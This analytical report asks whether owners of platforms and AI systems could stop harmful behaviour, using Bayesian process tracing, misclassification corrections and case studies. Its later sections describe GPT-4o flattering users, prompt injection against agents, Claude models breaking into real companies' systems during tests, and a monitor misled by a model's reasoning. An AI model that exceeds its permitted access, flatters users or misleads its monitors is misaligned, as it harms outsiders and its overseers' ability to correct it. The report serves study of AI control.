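On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that most of the coordination took place on September 12, when Amodei published his first essay and leaders of the other three companies publicly responded favorably. The subscribers argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

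The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. If they won, companies could not make private agreements of this kind, but they could still slow down individually or be bound by law. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the court had not certified a class of plaintiffs by early October. So far, the complaint is evidence of a legal risk but not of an illegal agreement.

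It also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. These employees knew the industry well, but they were asking for government support, which gave them a reason to emphasize the pressure.

The companies disagree about how much antitrust law stands in their way. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the work could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would grant these companies an exemption. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader may gain from a shared limit that makes it harder for others to catch up, so a company's support for a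 rule doesn't prove that competition left it no choice.

Anthropic was therefore able to delay one stage of its work, but its chief executive was unwilling to stop unless the others did too. The lawsuit also indicates that an agreement to go further together carries legal risks.

### Recording the owner's ability and the industry's separately

An investigator should record separately whether the owner was technically able to stop the behavior and whether the industry could have coordinated. Coordination matters most when the owner's losses from acting alone would have exceeded the limit.

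| Case | Could the owner stop the behavior? | Cost of acting alone | Could the industry have coordinated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's viral videos, 2017 | It reduced them | Bearable | Not needed for this cut |
| Meta's scam ads from China, 2024 | It more than halved their share of revenue from China | At most about 1.1% of revenue | Not needed for this cut |
| The two invented platforms | Yes | A quarter of profit | Yes, through a law |
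| Fast AI development, 2026 | Each company can delay its own training | Anthropic accepted six weeks but not a full stop | Unsettled |

Evidence for the last column includes how many companies would have to take part, whether they could check on one another, and whether a law could reach all of them. A rule that leaves out one strong competitor may only shift the behavior to that competitor. Lifland makes this point about AI, arguing that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

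In the invented market, either chief executive could have the enraging posts demoted this afternoon, and the ranking software would work as instructed. The posts keep spreading anyway, and both companies earn less than they could. Each company still controls its algorithm, but the people running the two companies have collectively failed to control the outcome. A law would help them, but better engineering would not. The Facebook bug that disabled demotion for months did call for better engineering, since no law could have helped the engineers find the fault.

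The argument about gradual disempowerment depends only on the collective failure, since it describes people losing influence because anyone who holds back falls behind. An investigator should count such a case as a society's failure to direct a technology, but not as an owner's loss of control over its algorithms. Competition can also lead to a real loss of control, because a company that chooses to skip safety tools to keep up with its rivals may later be unable to stop a behavior even when everyone agrees to.

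## Combining the evidence and correcting for misread cases

An investigator may have a leaked memo, an estimate of what a fix would have cost, and a graph showing a drop after a new law. Political scientists also have to combine different kinds of evidence to explain single events, such as a revolution or a tax reform, and many use a method called process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic evidence" in light of the investigator's questions and hypotheses. He suggests starting with a timeline, then looking for evidence that would confirm or count against each explanation.

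### Clues that eliminate and clues that confirm

Collier illustrates the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, dies of a blow to the head. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in his curried mutton. Only a member of Straker's household could have arranged for the curry, so Holmes can exclude Fitzroy Simpson, an outsider. In Collier's terms, the hypothesis that Simpson was guilty fails a hoop test, which a hypothesis must pass to survive. Passing such a test proves little, since Simpson carried a possible murder weapon and was still innocent.

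Finding a smoking gun nearly proves a hypothesis, but failing to find one does not disprove it. The curry is a smoking gun for the idea that the plot began in Straker's household. Collier calls weaker clues straws in the wind. One is that the dog did nothing when the horse disappeared, which suggests that the dog knew the intruder.

The claim that a platform's owner tolerated a harm has to pass a hoop test, which is that somebody with authority knew about the harm. Passing is not enough, because an owner can know about a harm and be unable to stop it. A smoking gun would be a record showing that staff tested a cheap fix, that it worked, and that an executive shelved it. Most tolerated harms probably leave no such record, so an investigator who fails to find one should become only slightly less confident that the owner tolerated the harm.

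How much a clue proves also depends on the investigator's assumptions. Simpson's timid manner would rule him out if timid people never killed anyone, but otherwise it only makes his guilt less likely. Similarly, a team's failure to find the cause of a fault rules out toleration only if the owner had no blunter way to stop the harm.

### Turning clues into odds

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, see no need to sort clues into named types, because evidence can favor an explanation to any degree. They use Bayes' rule instead. The investigator imagines that one explanation is true and judges how likely the clue would then be, and does the same for a rival explanation. The ratio of the two probabilities shows how far the clue should move the odds:

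new odds = old odds × P(clue if tolerated) ÷ P(clue if uncontrollable)

Suppose the hypothetical video company kept recommending investment scams throughout 2023 and 2024. An investigator starts by assuming it is equally likely that the company tolerated the scams or was unable to control them, then finds a 2023 memo in which a vice president rejected a scam filter because it would reduce viewing. In 2025, a regulator orders the company to cut the scams, and they fall sharply within two months. All the probabilities below are invented.

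| Clue | Chance if tolerated | Chance if uncontrollable | Ratio | Odds of toleration so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scams last two years | 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Executive refuses a fix | 48% | 6% | 8 | 8 to 1 |
| Scams fall after the order | 60% | 10% | 6 | 48 to 1 |

The two years of scams do not change the odds, since they are equally likely under both explanations. The memo is strong evidence but not conclusive, because executives refuse many proposals, including some that would never have worked. The number of scams can also fall for reasons other than an order, such as a police raid. Odds of 48 to 1 correspond to a 98 percent probability that the company tolerated the scams.

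Multiplying 8 by 6 is correct only if, under each explanation, the memo doesn't change how likely the later fall was. But suppose the filter and the regulator's figures both concerned scams that use celebrities' faces, which are easier to detect than the rest. The memo is then already evidence that this part of the problem was fixable, so the fall is less surprising even if the company could not control scams as a whole. If the chance of the fall under inability rises from 10 to 30 percent, the fall multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 6, and the final odds are 16 to 1, or a probability of 94 percent. In more extreme cases, a further clue adds nothing, as when ten newspaper articles report on the same leaked memo.

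The starting odds also matter. A reader who began at 4 to 1 against toleration would end at 12 to 1 in favor if the clues were independent, but at only 4 to 1 in favor (80 percent) if they overlapped. Fairfield and Charman suggest calling evidence "decisive" only if it moves the odds by a factor of about 1,000, and the video company's memo and graph fall far short of that.

### Naming the rival explanations

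The same clue can be strong evidence against one rival explanation and nearly useless against another. Fairfield and Charman's main example is a 2005 reform in Chile that ended a tax subsidy for the rich. The right-wing opposition's candidate had been complaining about inequality, and the president publicly challenged the candidate to support the reform. Fairfield had argued that the opposition accepted the reform because of this challenge. Members of the governing coalition told her they had considered ending the subsidy several times before but had given up each time because the right resisted.

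Fairfield and Charman judge this testimony 1,000 times as likely under her explanation as under a rival explanation based on Chile's cooperative party system, because that system had been the same in the earlier years. But they judge it only twice as likely as under another rival, in which the subsidy had become less valuable to the right's wealthy supporters. They therefore advise against comparing a hypothesis with its negation, which combines rivals that predict different things.

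"Not uncontrollable" is too vague in the same way for the video company, because the fix might have cost more than the limit on bearable cost. Excessive cost would also explain why the vice president refused the fix and why the scams fell once the company had to act. Suppose the investigator gives toleration, excessive cost and inability the same starting probability, and finds the memo and the fall in scams just as likely under excessive cost as under toleration. The odds become 48 to 48 to 1, and the probability of toleration drops from 98 percent to 49 percent. The memo and the fall nearly rule out inability, but the investigator needs an estimate of the fix's cost to choose between toleration and excessive cost.

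When someone reports a fact, Fairfield and Charman treat as evidence only that the person said it, because a speaker's reasons to mislead depend on which explanation is true. For Facebook's misinformation fix, the evidence is that Anna Stepanov told her colleagues what Mark Zuckerberg had said. If Zuckerberg had really doubted that the fix would work, she would have had little reason to say instead that he was worried about engagement.

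Fairfield and Charman admit that social scientists have no objective way to choose the probabilities, and that numbers can make vague judgments look precise. Their Bayesian analysis of the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered that case and three others. They expect the method to help most when people disagree. Two investigators who reach different verdicts on the video company can use it to find out whether they started from different odds or disagree about how often executives refuse useless fixes.

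The same arithmetic can support a finding of inability. Facebook's engineers spent about five months looking for the fault that had disabled demotion, and the company treated it as an emergency. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company would search this hard in 50 percent of cases where it could not stop a harm but in only 5 percent of cases where it tolerated one. Even odds would become 10 to 1 in favor of inability. The surge also ended when the engineers repaired the fault, with no new law or penalty to prompt them. If that doubles the odds, after allowing for overlap with the long search, they become 20 to 1, or about 95 percent. This conclusion applies only to Facebook's ability to restore demotion during those months, since it could still have suspended repeat offenders.

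### Which cases get into the sample

Even if an investigator classifies every case correctly, a collection of cases can give a misleading picture of how often owners lose control. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows a similar problem in research on economic growth. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid growth often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five had repressed or co-opted their labor movements, so many scholars concluded that labor repression helps economies grow. When Geddes scored labor repression across a much wider set of developing countries, the relationship disappeared, because governments in slow-growing countries repressed labor just as often.

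People who study only lasting platform harms make a similar mistake, because they leave out the harms that owners fixed. Relying on leaks adds another distortion, because a whistleblower has more reason to copy a memo in which an executive rejects a safety measure than a report of a bug that nobody could explain. Suppose a platform had 200 harmful behaviors over a decade and fixed half of them within a year. If 30 percent of the tolerated harms leaked but only 10 percent of the other lasting ones, the leaks would overstate the share of lasting harms that the owner tolerated.

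| Cases the investigator studies | Fixed | Tolerated | Unnoticed | Uncontrollable | Share uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 100 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 10% |
| Lasting harms | 0 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| Leaked lasting harms | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 8% |

Studying only lasting harms doubles the share that the company could not control, and relying on leaks then more than halves it. The two distortions nearly cancel here only because of the numbers chosen. None of the three percentages measures how often the company failed when it tried. If it seriously tried to stop the 100 harms it fixed and the 20 it could not control, it failed 17 percent of the time.

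Databases of AI incidents, which mostly collect news reports of harm, have similar gaps. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in one. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the report then has to be collected and judged relevant. Differences at each filter compound. If a dramatic scandal had a 90 percent chance of passing each one, it would reach the database 53 percent of the time, while a slow, obscure fault with a 60 percent chance at each would reach it only 5 percent of the time.

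*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, describes the same problem with gradual harms such as emotional dependency, which "rarely produce a discrete reportable event". According to the paper, one product can also generate many incidents. The Reuters documents on Meta's scam ads, for example, could count as one case or half a dozen, so an investigator should define a case before counting.

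An investigator could get a better sample by drawing cases at random from a list compiled for another purpose, such as a company's bug log, its register of experiments or a regulator's complaint files. Such lists have gaps too, but they would include harms that the company fixed quickly and faults too dull for a journalist to write about.

### Having two people classify each case

Different people may classify the same case differently. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that classifications of AI incidents vary with people's experience and understanding, and that some entries may not count as incidents under every definition. One safeguard is to have two people read the same files and classify each case without seeing each other's answers. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) did something similar with 962 AI incidents. Two of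 the researchers labeled the groups each incident had harmed and cross-checked the labels for consistency.

Simply counting how often two readers agree makes them look more reliable than they are, because they would sometimes agree by luck. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

Here a is the share of cases on which the readers agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each reader classifies 100 cases and calls 60 tolerated, 20 uncontrollable and 20 undecided. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 44 percent of cases. If they actually agree on 72 percent, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The investigator should calculate kappa before the readers discuss their disagreements, because afterward they may agree on everything.

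High agreement between readers doesn't show that they are right, because two people who read the same one-sided collection of leaks may make the same mistake in every case.

The readers should also be allowed to leave a case undecided. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes and technical details is unavoidable. News reports seldom explain why a system failed, and companies seldom do either. Richards and colleagues found that, after the database began recording official responses, only 5.8 percent of new incidents had one.

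An investigator should not drop the undecided cases. If 60 of 100 cases are tolerated, 10 uncontrollable and 30 undecided, the uncontrollable share could be anything from 10 to 40 percent. Dropping the 30 would give 14 percent, which is right only if the undecided cases split in the same proportions as the decided ones. They may well split differently, because a refused fix leaves a memo, while an unexplained fault may leave only a confused series of bug reports.

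### Working back from a wrong count

Readers will still misclassify some cases. If the investigator knows roughly how often, they can estimate the true share of cases in each category with a formula from medical testing. Rogan and Gladen (1978) showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how many people have a disease, and explained how to adjust it.

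Suppose that 100 of 1,000 lasting harms are uncontrollable. Readers recognize 90 of these, but they also misread half of the other 900 as uncontrollable, perhaps because they assume that if a harm lasted, nobody could stop it. They would report 90 + 450 = 540 uncontrollable cases, or 54 percent, when the true figure is 10 percent. Only one in six of the cases they reported would be uncontrollable.

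To work backward, let t be the true share, p the apparent share, s the share of uncontrollable cases that readers recognize, and f the share of other cases that they misread as uncontrollable. Correct and mistaken labels together make up the apparent share:

p = st + f(1 − t)

Moving f to the left side gives p − f = t(s − f), so

t = (p − f) ÷ (s − f)

In the example, t is (0.54 − 0.50) ÷ (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.10. With these error rates, readers would classify 50 percent of harms as uncontrollable even if none were, and 90 percent if all were. The 54 percent they reported is a tenth of the way from 50 to 90.

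The correction can make a large difference. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to search British police logs for signs that people were vulnerable. For one kind of vulnerability, the model put 17.3 percent of cases in its "uncertain" category. After the researchers adjusted for errors that human reviewers had found, the estimate was 5.7 percent. False alarms distort a count most when the thing being counted is rare, as with the rule-breaking posts in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) and the bad photos in the earlier moderation example.

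Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who dismisses nearly every claim of inability as an excuse might recognize only 20 percent of the uncontrollable cases and never label any other case uncontrollable. If the true share of uncontrollable cases were 10 percent, this reader would report 2 percent. The formula again recovers the true share, since 0.02 ÷ 0.20 is 0.10.

The formula can't help if a reader who misses most uncontrollable harms finds none. Suppose that 2 of 50 harms are uncontrollable and the reader has a 20 percent chance of recognizing each. The reader will miss both 64 percent of the time, and the formula will then estimate their share as zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem with an AI model that checked other AI systems' conversations and recognized about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. When the checker flags nothing, reweighting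 its results can't recover the true rate, so people have to review the conversations themselves. Likewise, finding no uncontrollable harms in a collection of leaks doesn't show that such harms are rare.

### When the error rates are uncertain

Small changes in the error rates can greatly change the corrected share. In the table, the apparent share is fixed at 54 percent, readers are assumed to recognize 90 percent of uncontrollable cases, and only the rate at which they misread the other cases varies.

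| Other cases misread as uncontrollable | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 40% | 28% |
| 45% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 52% | 5% |
| 55% | −3% (impossible) |

An investigator who is unsure whether readers misread 40 or 52 percent of the other cases can say only that the true share is between 5 and 28 percent. An impossible, negative share is still useful. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed count in that case, so the investigator can discard those rates.

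Chance adds further uncertainty, which the formula magnifies because it divides by s − f. With 100 cases, an apparent share of 54 percent and exactly known error rates, the 95 percent range for the true share is roughly 0 to 34 percent. With 1,000 cases, it is about 2 to 18 percent. In an HIV survey in East Africa described by Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3 percent) tested positive. The corrected estimate was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 people.

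Repeating the calculation many times with slightly different data can account for all of this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this method to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer draws a new random sample of papers and new error rates consistent with the validation data, then applies the correction. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

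Error rates measured on one set of cases may be wrong for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied AI models that grade other models' answers. On biology questions, one grader's s − f was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the more accurate one look worse, with high apparent confidence. Similarly, after years of leaks and lawsuits, readers might be good at classifying Meta's harms but poor at classifying those of a more secretive company. An investigator who used Meta's error rates for both could rank the two companies in the wrong order.

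An investigator could measure the error rates for platform harms using cases in which a court or a leak has opened most of the internal record. One group of readers would first classify each case from press coverage alone, and a second group would then classify it from the full record. If the first group misread about half of the harms that the owner could have controlled, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points would take nearly 400 such harms. Courts and leaks have almost certainly opened the records of far fewer. The investigator should therefore publish a wide range or, as Mengesha and colleagues recommend when plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100, give no estimate.

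## Forecasting owners' control of AI agents from the record

Forecasting how well owners will control AI agents requires estimating how often they will seriously try to stop a harmful behavior and how often those attempts will succeed. Platform harms that owners tolerated are evidence about their willingness to act, and serious attempts that failed are about their ability.

### What each category predicts

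Let w be the chance that an owner makes a serious attempt to stop a harm it knows about, and a the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If harms end only when owners stop them, the chance that a harm lasts is

1 − wa

The table gives invented figures for two industries.

| | Industry A | Industry B |
|---|---|---|
| Owners make a serious attempt | 30% | 95% |
| Serious attempts succeed | 80% | 25% |
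| Harms last | 76% | 76% |
| Harms would last if a law made every owner try | 20% | 75% |

Someone who knew only that 76 percent of harms lasted could not tell the industries apart. If they assumed that A's owners had always tried to end the harms, they would conclude that 24 percent of serious attempts succeed, when the true figure is 80 percent. A government that made this mistake with AI agents might give up on rules that would have worked. Someone who assumed that B's owners had hardly tried would expect a law to end most of the harms, though three-quarters would remain. A government might then let companies deploy agents that nobody can stop, in the belief that the companies could control them if required to.

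A company that never tries leaves no evidence about a. Mark Zuckerberg's reported answer to Anna Stepanov is evidence that Facebook would refuse a fix that reduced engagement. The evidence that the fix could slow the spread of false content comes from tests his staff had already run. Without those tests, it would be unclear whether Facebook tolerated the false content or could not control it. A long list of refused safety measures should therefore make a forecaster pessimistic about owners' willingness to act, but it is not evidence that the measures would work.

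The remaining categories lead to different predictions. If platform owners often failed to notice harms, AI companies will probably miss behaviors that their tests don't measure. If fixes were often too expensive, control of agents will depend partly on whether safeguards get cheaper. Cases of chosen inability, in which owners had decided not to build tools they later needed, suggest that an AI company that skips a safety tool this year may need it before it can build it.

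### How few serious attempts remain

Most of the platform cases provide little evidence about owners' ability to control their platforms. TikTok reportedly judged its 60-minute prompt by publicity, Meta's scam team may have worked under a tight limit on lost revenue, and Facebook had two Burmese-speaking reviewers for all of Myanmar. Excluding such cases, a fairly generous investigator might count four serious attempts to reduce a harm substantially. Meta more than halved the banned share of its revenue from China, YouTube cut its recommendations of conspiracy videos, and Meta reduced the skew in its housing ads. Twitter's campaign against vaccine misinformation apparently failed.

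Suppose the investigator starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After k failures in n attempts, the estimated failure rate is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One failure in four attempts gives an estimated failure rate of 2 ÷ 6, or one third. This is higher than the observed 25 percent because a uniform prior adds the equivalent of one success and one failure to the data. The 95 percent interval runs from about 5 percent to 72 percent. The chance that serious attempts fail more often than they succeed is still 19 percent, down from 50 percent before the investigator looked at any cases.

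One debatable case can change the estimate a lot. Facebook's engineers had not found the fault in the demotion system by the end of 2021, and counting this case as a second failure would raise the estimate to 43 percent, with an interval from 12 to 78 percent. Ten failures in 40 attempts would narrow the interval to roughly 14 to 40 percent, but nobody has a list of 40 attempts. These intervals account only for chance, not for misclassified cases or for the fact that many of the cases came to light through leaks and lawsuits.

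### Why feeds are an imperfect guide to agents

Even this rough estimate applies to AI agents only if the agents and the means of controlling them resemble feeds and ranking weights. X can lower the points it assigns to a reply and calculate the new order of a feed from the same predictions. An AI developer has no comparable number to adjust for caution, so it trains a model by rewarding some responses more than others, then tests the model to find out what it has learned.

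Unlike a feed, which shows people posts, an agent can run code, send messages and use passwords. An hour-long fault may therefore do damage that switching the agent off won't undo. An agent may also react to a safeguard by looking for a way around it, as spammers do on platforms but ranking formulas do not.

Platform owners and AI companies can both withdraw a product, restore an earlier version, or pay people to review what the system does. The platform record is more useful for predicting whether owners will be willing to control their agents than whether they will be able to, since AI companies, like platforms, answer to users, investors and rivals. But the incentives can differ. An agent that deletes a customer's files harms the person who pays for it, so its owner has a stronger reason to fix it than Meta had to remove scam ads.

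Cases that involve AI models are better evidence, although there are few of them and most are recent.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively eager to please. It flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company finished the release on a Friday and realized by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

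OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People had chosen how much each reward counted, as they choose ranking weights. But each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI discovered their combined effect only after release.

The evidence is mixed on whether OpenAI noticed the problem beforehand. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call". Platforms have made similar mistakes by trusting experiments that measured what users responded to but not the harm.

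OpenAI ended the behavior within days of recognizing it. That is strong evidence that the company could replace a model, but much weaker evidence that it could train one to be exactly as agreeable as it wanted. Replacing the model worked because OpenAI ran it on its own computers and had kept an older version. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall the copies. An investigator who collected only lasting harms would have left this case out.

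Users who had grown attached to GPT-4o objected when OpenAI later moved to retire it. Objections like these give a company a reason to keep a model, but a company that gives in to them has chosen to keep the model and could still withdraw it.

### Grok's sexualized images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress women and children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok from the week of New Year's Day and found people in "minimal attire" in 53 percent of the images.

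The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By January 15, X had announced restrictions. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, X said it had stopped the public Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing anywhere in the world, and was blocking all users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Ofcom welcomed the restrictions but continued its investigation.

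X therefore knew of the problem by January 5 at the latest. As a crude remedy, it could have switched off image editing while it built a filter. Nobody has published an estimate of what that would have cost, but going ten days without one feature would probably not have been unreasonably expensive. X therefore probably tolerated the images for at least those ten days. The restrictions came quickly once regulators were involved, which also suggests that X had been tolerating the images.

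A statement quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) gave a different explanation, that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" sometimes produces unexpected results. This may explain some of the images, but it is a poor explanation for most of them because, according to Vergnolle, users needed only simple text prompts.

It is less clear how well the restrictions worked. Taylor Wessing cites reports that on the morning of January 15, people in Britain, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on Grok's platform. xAI, the company that makes Grok, had failed to delete those images, and if they were new, its filter had failed as well. Neither failure would show that xAI could not stop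 Grok from producing such images, unless it had also tried making Grok refuse to edit photographs of people at all.

Legal pressure has continued. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the British member of parliament Jess Asato asked the court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. Ofcom published another update on its investigation in October, and an EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December. An investigator could treat the ban as a shift in incentives and count new images before and after it, ideally with the same prompts and accounts.

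### Instructions hidden in what agents read

AI agents also have a weakness that developers have not eliminated. An agent that reads emails, web pages or documents may find instructions that somebody planted there and follow them instead of the user's request. Both reach the model as text, so the planted instructions have to be distinguished from the request by context. Developers can train models to ignore planted instructions and can add filters, but attackers can keep changing the wording.

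Inability is a more plausible explanation here than it was for flattery or image editing, because developers earn nothing from this weakness and their customers want it gone. But whether developers count as unable to control it depends on the standard, as it did with copies of the Christchurch video. Probably no developer today could guarantee that an agent with free access to the web and a user's accounts will never obey a planted instruction. A developer could still prevent much of the damage by requiring a person to approve risky actions, or by keeping private accounts out of reach while the agent reads material from strangers. Those limits make an agent slower and less useful, so some of the remaining risk exists because developers and customers are unwilling to accept them.

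### Claude's break-ins during security tests

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of agents that did what their owner did not want. In July 2026, it reported that its Claude models had broken into three organizations' real computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident. In each test, Anthropic asked a model to find a secret on a fictional company's computer and told it that it had no internet access, although it did.

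One outside partner built all four tests and mistakenly left the internet connection open. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly isolated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore calls the incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four separate model failures.

No one noticed the open connection, and closing it would have taken little effort. The earliest incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. In that run, the model accidentally made its own task impossible and tried to abort, but a second configuration error kept the test running. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into an outside system. An owner can hardly claim that a model refused to stop when the owner's own software kept it running after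 it tried to stop.

The open connection let the models reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why they attacked them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository used by Python programmers. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One company's system leaked its login details, which the model used to enter that company's database.

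Throughout the run, Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation. Anthropic largely accepted this in its July report but not in its September assessment. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the run, one piece at a time, the copies judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognized such evidence only about 1 percent of the time.

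The researchers also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent without the added signs, but it acted outside the test in about 45 percent of replays either way. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet made it abandon that route to the upload every time.

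Direct instructions worked too, but their effect faded. Without a reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch, Mythos 5 never stopped in the replays. It stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 percent when the reminder came three steps earlier. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. With a notice forbidding access, it acted against the company in 23 percent of replays, down from 69 percent, and a firm note from the operator ended this activity. A person watching these tests could probably have stopped them, but they ran for between 10 and 34 hours without anyone stepping in.

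Anthropic had been trying to prevent this kind of behavior before the incidents, and the effort had enough authority to disrupt model development. One suspected cause is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing the task properly. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of an earlier model's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks.

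But Anthropic also left out training that would probably have helped. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting around a restriction. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

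The decision resembles Facebook's choice of a weaker filter for posts that were "bad for the world", but Facebook's team knew that more objectionable posts would remain, whereas Anthropic had only faint signs that its model would behave worse. Anthropic's decision was closer to a chosen inability than to clear toleration, and it was made on poor information and affected only part of the problem.

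After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, required its partners to check that their tests were sealed, and built monitors that block escape attempts as they happen. When it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging, but the simulation was designed to provoke bad behavior, and the newer models took these actions only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake.

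A monitor that reads transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. This result has no close parallel on platforms because ranking models don't write justifications that could mislead a platform's filters.

The verdict again depends on what the owner had to achieve. Anthropic could easily have kept its test agents away from outside systems, but by September 2026 it had not managed to train a model that reliably leaves real systems alone when that isolation fails. A forecaster could provisionally count the training effort as a serious attempt that failed, though the newer models' results suggest that a later deadline might change the verdict.

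Nearly all of this evidence comes from the owner, Anthropic. Admitting that a product attacked strangers is bad for business, which makes the account more credible. But Anthropic also wants the industry to slow down, and delayed its own training in November, so it has some reason to emphasize how hard these problems are. It has released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers now have the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

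### Will institutions keep control?

These cases concern single companies and their models. Forecasts about society as a whole also depend on how much work people hand over to agents and on whether anyone could take it back.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread much as earlier technologies did, and compare it with electricity and the internet. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast it transforms society. They regard institutions as an important source of stability. On this view, a hospital's approval process or a court's rules of evidence would slow the transfer of decisions to machines and leave time to correct mistakes. But Kapoor and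 colleagues do not expect this to happen automatically, and think institutions need serious reform. They also think society should prepare to withstand failures as well as try to prevent them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the longer version of the argument introduced earlier, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect competition to weaken those institutions. As companies handed over more work, AI systems would do too much, too quickly, for people to check. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. They stress that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because most people could lose their influence even if every owner controlled its own agents perfectly.

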